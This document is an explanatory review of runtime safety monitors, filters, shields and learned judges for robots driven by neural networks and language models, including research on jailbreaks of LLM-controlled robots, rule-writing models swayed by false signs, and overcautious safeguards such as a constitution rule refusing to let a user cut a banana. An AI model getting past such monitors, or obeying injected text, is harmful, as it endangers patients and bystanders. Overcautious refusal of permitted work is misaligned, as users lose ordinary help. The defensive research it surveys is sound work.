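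In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a "generator" proposes actions. The generator can be a trained network, a language model or anything else. Before each decision, a gate computes a set of safe actions. If the proposed action is in the set, the robot carries it out; otherwise, a backup takes over. Wan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability of a violation that is the same for every generator, even an adversarial one with access to the true state of the world. Developers can therefore retrain or replace a network without repeating the safety argument. A bad network makes the backup take over more often but does not raise the limit.

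The result depends on three conditions:

- No command reaches the motors without passing the gate.
- Engineers have established beforehand that the backup is safe.
- The gate's set is very unlikely to contain even one unsafe action.

The last condition rules out a common kind of check. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe ones, with independent errors. If a network makes only unsafe proposals and keeps trying until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 40 per cent within 10 tries and 92 per cent within 50. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the network is not malicious. Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate use a fixed calculation and admit only actions that are safe in every state the sensors cannot rule out. Repeating a proposal then gains nothing, and the only uncertainty left at the gate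 is about the state of the world.

That uncertainty has a price no gate can avoid. Suppose the records do not show whether a patient has had his painkiller. Wan and colleagues proved that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the gate permits something unsafe when he has already had the dose, and β is the probability that it refuses the dose when he needs it. The number δ measures how well the available information separates the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the hospital accepts an α of 0.05, the gate will refuse at least 85 per cent of the doses that patients in this position need.

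### The Simplex design

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for systems that watch a machine while it runs and intervene when necessary. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers without stopping the machine. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller and a monitor that chooses between them. If a neural network drives a ward robot, the following happens many times a second:

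1. The network proposes a command for the wheels.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and speed at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. If the backup could still bring the robot to safety from there, the monitor passes the command.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. Once the robot is well away from the limit, the monitor can return control to the network.

The guarantee depends on step 3. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the robot to safety from it without breaking the rule. The robot must start in a recoverable state, and the monitor permits only commands that lead to another recoverable state. The backup can therefore always bring the robot to safety without breaking the rule, whatever the network proposes.

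Simplex replaces the network's command completely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, also describes filters, which change the command only as much as the safety rule requires. Averaging the two controllers' commands would be riskier, because if the network steers left around a patient and the backup steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight at the patient.

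### Distance, speed and braking

For a robot approaching an obstacle, the simplest backup is to brake. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when its distance *d* from the obstacle satisfies

*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

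and otherwise brakes or stands still. Here *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking power, *A* its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two checks. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its present speed. The second allows for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates as hard as it can until the next check and then has to brake from the higher speed.

Suppose a hospital robot is moving at 1 metre a second, can speed up or slow down by 1 metre a second every second, and checks its distance from the obstacle 20 times a second. Stopping takes 0.5 metres and the second term adds about 0.1, so the robot may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 0.6 metres away.

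Now the network commands full acceleration with a parked bed 0.7 metres ahead, and the monitor allows it. At the next check, the robot is moving at 1.05 metres a second and the bed is 0.649 metres away. The formula now gives a minimum distance of 0.659 metres, so the monitor applies the brakes. The robot stops after 0.551 metres, about 10 centimetres short of the bed, even if the network keeps commanding full speed.

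A monitor would fail here if it blocked only commands that would cause a collision before the next check. It would let the robot come within about 5 centimetres of the bed while moving so fast that it needs at least half a metre to stop.

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify the formula for all values of these quantities and for both straight and curved paths. Their model does not specify how the controller chooses among the permitted movements, so the proof applies whether a neural network or a planner makes the choice.

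Moving people make the guarantee weaker and the required distances longer. If a patient might walk towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the distance in this example rises to about 1.7 metres. Even then, Mitsch and colleagues guarantee only that the robot will be standing still if the two collide. They point out that such a robot might stop where nobody has room to avoid it, and proved a stricter rule that also leaves others enough space to brake.

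The condition on the backup also applies to actions that have little to do with speed. A robot may lift a patient only if the backup can put her down safely at every stage, so the monitor must refuse to start the lift if the battery might run out halfway. If the robot has agreed to watch a confused patient while the nurse is away, standing still is not an adequate backup, and the robot must at least be able to summon somebody else. A formula identifies the recoverable states for braking, but someone has to make an ethical judgement about what counts as recovery when the robot is watching a confused patient.

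### A neural network on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried the Simplex design on a wheeled robot intended for tasks such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The network had learned to drive from recordings of a person controlling the robot. The backup was a conventional path-following program with two settings. For each setting, a laptop took about 100 minutes to calculate the states from which the program could recover.

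With that work done in advance, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The robot issued a command every 50 milliseconds, so the monitor could check every one.

Jäger and colleagues first tested the monitor in a simulation that used the same equations of motion as the advance calculation. They replaced the network with the path-following program, deliberately reversing its steering. Predicting one command ahead was enough, and the simulated robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres in 4,000 runs.

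When the real robot had similar faults, the same one-command prediction let it stray between 5.4 and 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and sensor noise. Predicting ten commands ahead allowed deviations of up to 1.11 metres, while predicting fifteen kept the robot within 0.69 metres in every test.

Jäger and colleagues then let the network drive the robot three times round an urban test track, with the monitor predicting twelve commands ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path except at the start and finish. The backup took over about once per run, never for much more than a second.

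The guarantee failed in these trials because the equations did not match the robot; the network's opacity caused no trouble. The engineers restored the safety margin by experiment, so there is good evidence, but no longer a proof, that the robot is safe on tracks like these.

### Shielding a network while it learns

Some networks learn by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. Such a network makes mistakes during training, so checking it only once training is over would be too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed a monitor that works during training as well as afterwards. They called it a shield, and designers build it in four steps:

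1. They write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One example is that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.
2. They make a simplified model of the robot's surroundings with a finite number of states. The model can leave out detail, but it must allow for everything the surroundings might do that affects the rule.
3. A program treats the rule as a game in which the surroundings make the worst possible moves. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
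4. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

The shield can give the network a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace its choice if that choice is unsafe. Either way, the network is free to find the most rewarding safe behaviour.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the third step with the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the program must mark the states in which it is too late to brake. The unmarked states correspond to the recoverable states of the Simplex design, but here a program computes both the states and the safe responses from the rule and the model.

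A hospital could use a shield to ensure that a robot learning its delivery routes never blocks a doorway when an emergency team needs it. The shield would keep the robot out of the doorway whenever the team could arrive before the robot had time to leave. But if the designers' model left out a lift the team can use, the shield might let the robot in when it could not leave in time.

### What a logical description of a network contains

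Monitors, filters and shields deal with actions, but the substrate also has to check modules before they are installed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that logic can describe any module. In support, they cite techniques for turning a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into first-order formulas. They also cite the Curry–Howard isomorphism, a correspondence between programs and proofs.

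They are right that logic can represent a network. A common type of artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if this is positive and zero otherwise. For a neuron with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, sum *s* and output *y*, the formulas might be:

*s* = 0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 0.1

(*s* > 0 ⇒ *y* = *s*) ∧ (¬(*s* > 0) ⇒ *y* = 0)

A large network needs a very long list of such formulas, but a program can write the list automatically. The list describes exactly how the network calculates its outputs.

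Suppose COLT, the empathy module, is such a network and its makers submit these formulas as its declaration. The theorem prover combines them with the robot's ban on illegal acts and finds no contradiction, because formulas about weights contain no terms for illegal acts, drugs or patients. To connect the formulas to the ban, somebody would have to add premises stating which inputs show a patient in need and which outputs amount to selling drugs. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Engineers train networks on such tasks largely because nobody has a formula for the combinations of those numbers that show a patient in pain.

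A module that chooses from a fixed list of tasks is easy to declare, even if its choices are unpredictable. If the list has twenty tasks, such as "fetch water", the supplier can truthfully declare that the module may request any of them. The substrate can then examine every task in advance, without predicting which one the module will choose. This is true whether the module chooses at random or uses a neural network. Declaring a module's outputs is harder when it produces joint speeds, which have no labels.

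Some properties of a network can be stated without defining harm. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the network never requests acceleration when the scanner reports an obstacle within 0.6 metres. The distance and the acceleration are both specified as ranges of numbers, so a verification program can check the property against the network's formulas. But each neuron has two cases, depending on whether its sum is positive, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verification programs can exclude many combinations at once, but current robot models have billions of weights.

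*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts "remains out of reach" and treats runtime enforcement as a practical complement. Runtime enforcement works well for the property about acceleration, because a monitor with the braking formula blocks the acceleration even if no one has proved that the network will never command it.

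### From camera images to motor commands

Unlabeled outputs are now common in robotics. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sponge in the basket", and produces the robot's movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) traces these models from the RT series, which showed that such training carries over to a variety of tasks, to later models such as OpenVLA and the π series. These models can turn images into movement without writing down a plan.

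The substrate can still read an instruction such as "take the morphine to bed 14" and refuse it. But approving an instruction does not determine which movements the model will produce. The model might mistake one bottle for another, and the arm positions and gripper commands it outputs do not include the bottle's name.

Researchers have therefore put fixed safety filters between the model and the arm. *VLSA* (2025) represents the robot's gripper and the relevant obstacles as ellipsoids and changes the model's command as little as possible to keep them apart. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. Its filter makes its own map of the free space around the robot because the model's inputs do not include one.

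In 1,600 simulated trials, the filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the share in which the robot also completed its task from 18.3 to 52.1 per cent. But in one group of tasks, which varied the object the robot had to handle, overall success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the model sometimes kept reaching for an object the filter blocked it from touching.

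Even a collision filter needs information about the robot's task, since a robot that avoids all contact cannot pick anything up. On a real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used the task description to identify the object and its destination, and removed both from the obstacle map. On a hospital ward, somebody would have to specify that the robot may touch a patient's wrist to take his pulse but not the wound beside it.

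A filter can also make a network much less useful. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, gave a real robot arm two tasks, with an obstacle on the direct path each time. They ran the π0.5 model 20 times on each task under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Runs without a collision, per task | Sponge in basket | Drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no filter | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
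| Ordinary training, with filter | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Training on varied paths, with filter | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Training on ways round obstacles, with filter | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

With an ordinarily trained model, the filter prevented every collision but also nearly every success, because it pushed the arm into positions that had not occurred in training, and the model could not continue from there. A model trained on the same number of demonstrations but a wider range of movements succeeded more often with the filter than the ordinary model had without it.

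This training did not replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off for the sponge task, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones.

An ethical substrate would probably have the same effect on a network trained without it. Each refusal could put the robot in a situation its training did not cover. The substrate would still prevent the forbidden actions, but a hospital whose robots failed 19 of 20 deliveries would have a strong reason to remove it.

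The filters also guarantee only that the arm won't collide with obstacles, and only if the sensors locate those obstacles correctly. They would not stop the arm from bringing a patient the wrong tablets, as long as it hit nothing on the way.

### Fixed checks on language-model planners

A language model that plans by calling tools is easier to check because its outputs are labeled. A tool is a function the model can request by name, such as deliver(paracetamol, 2 tablets, bed 12). A gate between the model and its tools can check the drug, dose and bed against the prescription before anything moves, without examining the model's weights.

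*AuthGuard-R* describes a gate of this kind, which allows only actions within a signed mission's policy. A hospital could write similar rules about which tools the model may call, how often, in what order and with what doses.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. When an agent proposes a change, it must go through an admission procedure before a gate will execute it. The gate enforces the procedure strictly, but the assessment of what the change means is probabilistic and depends on good calibration. In a hospital, such a gate could guarantee that no morphine leaves the cabinet without a pharmacist's approval, but not that the pharmacist was right to approve it.

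A fixed check also depends on accurate information in the call. If the model calls deliver(water, bed 12) while the robot is holding morphine, the check approves the call and the patient gets morphine. For a tool that sends written messages, a fixed rule can limit who receives them, but it cannot distinguish a true message about a patient's condition from a false one.

The tool may contain a learned component. If "deliver" starts a vision-language-action model, the gate approves the name of an action and the network determines the movements. The hospital could check the request against the prescription and use a filter to keep the arm away from obstacles. Picking up the right bottle would still depend on the network's training, unless a sensor at the gripper checked the bottle's label.

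## Learned perception and learned judges inside the substrate

A barcode scanner can confirm, without any learned software, that the robot's gripper holds morphine, but no equally simple sensor can tell a person from a coat on a chair. To enforce the rule "do not strike a person", the ethical substrate needs a program that finds people in camera images, and engineers build such programs by training neural networks. The robot may hit anyone the network misses, so the network is part of the trusted computing base.

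The robot can avoid the problem while driving by treating every object as an obstacle, but this doesn't work when it has to touch a patient to help her out of bed.

### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

Gordon Briggs argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that even a perfect ethical reasoner would not make a robot behave ethically. The robot still has to turn what it perceives into the facts the reasoner works with, such as "that soldier is surrendering". If those facts are wrong, the robot can act wrongly even when the reasoner makes no mistake.

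To isolate the problem, Briggs imagined a robot with a single ethical rule: it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Applying the rule is trivial, so any wrongdoing must come from the robot's information. A red tower belongs to somebody who is away. The robot refuses the order "knock down the red tower", but if the operator says "go straight" when the robot is facing the tower, it obeys, because it lacks the information that driving forward will knock the tower down. The designers can add that fact, but then the operator can have the robot topple a neighbouring tower onto the red one. If they add every fact that might matter, the robot may spend its time working through consequences instead of acting. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem.

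The operator can also lie. In Briggs's story, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The designers then make the robot trust its sensors over people, so the operator claims instead that the owner has given the tower away. The designers respond by making the robot disbelieve anyone who has ordered something unethical. This stops the liar, but an honest user who mixed up two towers can no longer correct the mistake. Briggs concluded that a robot would have to work out what people believe and intend, which is much harder than applying the rule about towers.

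The maker of a hospital robot therefore can't simply promise that the robot will never strike a person. It can promise that the robot will strike nobody as long as the detector reports everyone within two metres and locates them to within five centimetres. The chance of a violation is then at most

P(perception fails) + P(the rest fails while perception is correct)

A proof about the kernel or the braking rule reduces only the probability on the right. The condition is also much easier to state for distances than for consent. If a visitor tells the robot that the patient in bed 12 has agreed to an injection, the robot cannot check the claim by measuring a distance.

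### A complex channel and a simple one

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) offers a way to quantify such a promise. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The other system is hard-wired and so simple that its engineers might reasonably hope it has no design faults.

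Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure rates of two such channels to find how often both fail together, because some cases are difficult for both. Suppose two neural networks look for people, and in 1 per cent of cases the person is lying under a blanket. Each network misses 10 per cent of these people and nobody else, so each fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent among the blanket cases, both fail together once in 10,000 cases, which is a hundred times as often as the one in a million that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

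Littlewood and Rushby avoid this difficulty by using a different kind of probability for the simple channel. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could ever make it fail. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B fails too.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
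3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Once pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be related. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a cautious bound.

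In a hospital robot, A could be a neural network that steers around people and B a simple monitor that stops the robot. Suppose pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01. The robot then fails to protect somebody at most once in 100,000 demands. But if both channels get people's positions from the same detector, and it misses a person once in 10,000 demands, that miss rate adds directly to the total, because neither channel can respond to somebody who is absent from its data. The figures in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

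| Probability that the monitor is imperfect | Bound with correct perception | Bound with a shared perception error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

In the top row, perception accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk, and the robot may now fail about once in 9,000 demands. Halving the detector's error rate would lower the total risk by 45 per cent. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower it by only 8 per cent, and might take years of proof.

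The robot would be safer if the two channels used different sensors, such as a laser scanner for the monitor and a camera for the network. Nuclear engineers do this when they use temperature for one channel and pressure for another. The monitor should also avoid learned detectors if its makers want to use the bound. "Perfect" means free of faults, and nobody can show this for a network that recognises people, so pB would be close to 1 and the bound would be little better than pA alone.

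Separate sensors do not help if every program makes the same mistake about the scene. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm stays well clear of the pitcher, so the collision check passes, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They recommend that the robot treat such a relationship between objects as unknown rather than safe until it has looked from another angle or asked somebody.

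### Language models that write the rules

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) separates hazards that designers can describe by physical states, such as collisions, from hazards that also depend on what a situation means. Formal methods already give strong assurance against physical hazards. But a wet-floor sign means that the floor around it may be slippery, and a program that only measures distances will treat the sign as a small obstacle. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to write a robot's rules.

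Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system named RoboGuard to check the plans of a robot controlled by a language model:

1. Before the robot goes into service, its designers write general rules in English. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot explores, it maps the places and objects it finds.
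3. A separate language model combines the rules with the map and writes specific rules in temporal logic, for example that the robot must not go to the place where a person is standing.
4. A conventional program tests the planner's proposal against these rules. If the proposal breaks one, the program substitutes behaviour that obeys them.

The model that writes the rules never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot get it to drop a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model.

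The researchers tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They tried each attack on seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, with ten wordings of each task and three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The most effective attack succeeded in 92.3 per cent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's map and rules succeeded in 5.2 per cent of trials. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 attempts at the harmful tasks.

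Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the robot's behaviour always satisfies the specific rules, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore came from the rules. To write them, the language model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing its rules, and 12.8 per cent when it did not. The system also needs an accurate map, because it writes no rule to protect a person the map leaves out.

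Several of the same researchers later built CORE, which starts with neither a map nor specific rules. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model examines the robot's camera images and lists safe and unsafe areas, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Another network locates these areas, and a conventional filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones. CORE behaved correctly in 95.0 per cent of 60 simulated runs. A filter that only avoided obstacles did so in 50.0 per cent, because it allowed every harmless trip but prevented none of the unsafe ones. On a real four-legged robot, CORE behaved correctly in 86.6 per cent of 30 runs.

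In every run, the filter enforced the areas it received. All the failures came from errors in interpreting the scene or placing an area. In some simulated runs, the model recognised the hazard too late. It took about four seconds to process each image, and a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels about 4 metres in that time.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A language model can also apply written rules directly, without translating them into logic. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studies "robot constitutions", lists of plain-English rules that designers place at the start of every request to a model. The team generated many of the rules automatically. They started with photographs taken by robots in homes and offices, used an image model to add a hazard such as a chainsaw, and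 had a vision-language model write rules to prevent harm. They then used a process called auto-amending, which looks for situations where a rule gives the wrong answer and rewrites the rule to cover them.

Their ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. Its situations come from the edited photographs, American hospital records of injuries and invented dilemmas. To imitate a corrupted model, the team repeated the test but prompted the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. The table gives the rates of agreement.

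| Constitution | Normal model | "Corrupted" model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

A constitution added at most a few points when the model was working normally and far more when it was not. The comparison somewhat favors the constitution, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The top score probably also overstates the method's accuracy, since Sermanet and colleagues chose the best of 339 constitutions by their scores on the same questions. Even at that score, the model got about one answer in six wrong. The best constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, so few people would ever check it. In a live demonstration with another constitution, a rule about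 fragile items led the model to refuse to let a user cut a banana.

Sermanet and colleagues proposed putting the constitution in a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. This design closely resembles the 2015 ethical substrate, with a language model in place of the theorem prover. They did not build the full system, and they warn against using their constitutions in deployments that need safety guarantees.

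*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Given written descriptions, the three best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, were less accurate on videos, by 27 and 40 per cent respectively. Models also had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift within a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms. Every model broke such limits in more than 30 per cent of cases.

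Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model is significantly better than earlier ones at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. A humanoid robot using the model stopped when somebody came close and resumed once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026) calls this kind of test necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify the whole robot or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

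A hospital could not use this model as the judge in its substrate anyway. The terms in Google DeepMind's official model description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid safety-critical uses such as healthcare.

### A learned judge as a reference monitor

Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that every access must go through it. Designers can route every plan through a language model as easily as through a theorem prover, so learning is not an obstacle in itself. Speed is a more serious obstacle, because CORE needs four seconds per image, which is about 4,000 cycles of a 1 kHz motor loop. During that time, the filter enforces the latest rules it has, and nothing checks for new hazards.

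Anderson also required that no program be able to tamper with the monitor. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a model's weights, but an attacker can still change the model's verdicts by changing what it reads. RoboGuard keeps the user's instructions away from the model that writes the rules, but that model still reads a map whose contents come from the robot's surroundings, so a false sign on a ward door might influence the rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest marking where the text under examination begins and ends, so that the model can ignore any commands inside it. This makes an attack harder. A conventional checker does not need this defence because it never treats the text of a plan as instructions to follow.

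The requirement that people can analyse and test the whole mechanism is the hardest to meet. The seL4 proof covered about 10,000 lines of code, while CORE's model has 27 billion parameters. A smaller model would be easier to study, but when Ravichandran and colleagues tried a version with 12 billion, accuracy on their test images fell from 88 to 75 per cent. Even with a tiny model, the verifiers would have no specification to check it against, because nobody has a formula for "this area is dangerous".

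### Proof, statistics or an outside check

A learned judge therefore cannot belong to the trusted base by Anderson's standard. But without learned components, the substrate cannot recognise a person or a warning sign, so it cannot enforce any rule that depends on recognising them. A hospital that excludes all learned components has to give up these rules or keep its robots away from the tasks that need them.

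Another position is that statistical evidence can replace proof. Sizewell B's main protection system, for example, had to meet a failure rate but did not have to be proved perfect. Such evidence can require many trials. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a judge fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 successful trials. RoboGuard's 35 successes on the real robot would support a limit of only about 8 per cent, and even that is too optimistic because the trials were five wordings of each of seven tasks, so they were not fully independent. Trials also have to resemble real use, but an attacker looks for cases the testers missed. Each new version of the model also needs new evidence.

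CORE has a statistical guarantee that at least 90 per cent of trips will stay out of unsafe areas, provided the model's measured accuracy holds in practice. A hospital robot that made 50 trips a day could enter a forbidden area on five of them without violating the guarantee. That may be acceptable if the area is a wet floor, but not if it is an operating theatre.

The remaining option is to keep the learned part outside the trusted base and have a conventional program check its output. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that can intervene while a robot works, though so far only in simulation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a similar method for software agents prevented every violation in its benchmarks, and that language models can draft the formal rules from written policies. Those drafts can be wrong, and *LLM-Guided Safety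 Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that many methods for translating safety texts into logic still need people to review and correct the results.

RoboGuard only partly fits this design. Its planner is outside the trusted base because a proved check covers whatever it proposes. The model that writes the rules is inside because it writes them while the robot is working and nobody reviews them. If people had to approve each rule first, the model would not need to be trusted, but the robot could not respond to a hazard it had just found.

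A compromise is to let the model add prohibitions to an approved list but never remove any. Tsai and colleagues propose a similar design, in which a learned model may raise a new concern but may not change the policy. The approved rules still apply when the model misses a hazard, though a false alarm makes the robot refuse to do something harmless. This seems the most defensible use of a learned judge, at least for prohibitions, but false alarms could make it impractical. According to *RoboSafe* (2025), some earlier safeguards for robots blocked many harmless actions, and all those it tested did badly on hazards that develop over several steps, such as turning on a stove and then going to slice an apple.

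### Machinery law and safety standards

EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from January 2027, allows machine learning in safety functions. Manufacturers of most machines can assess their own products, but an independent body must take part in the assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and of machines with such systems built in.

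The Regulation also sets requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and area of movement. Manufacturers must make it possible to correct the machine at any time, to record data on its safety-related decisions, and to keep the records for a year. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes after the sale. The Regulation covers health and safety, so it could apply to a network that detects people near the robot's arm, but probably not to one that judges whether a patient has consented.

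Technical standards have been more cautious. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any level above the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known. For the second group, the additional measures include having a conventional component supervise the learned one. A large language model that makes ethical judgements would probably fall into the third group.

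Jindal and colleagues drew on industrial robot standards when they wrote the questions for ASIMOV-2.0, but answering them correctly does not make a model compliant with those standards. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind combines a model's reasoning about safety with lower-level systems for physical protection, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability of the company's models to detect people and stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A manufacturer that needs a safety-rated stop therefore has to add one, for example with a certified laser scanner that cuts power to the motors when anything comes too close.
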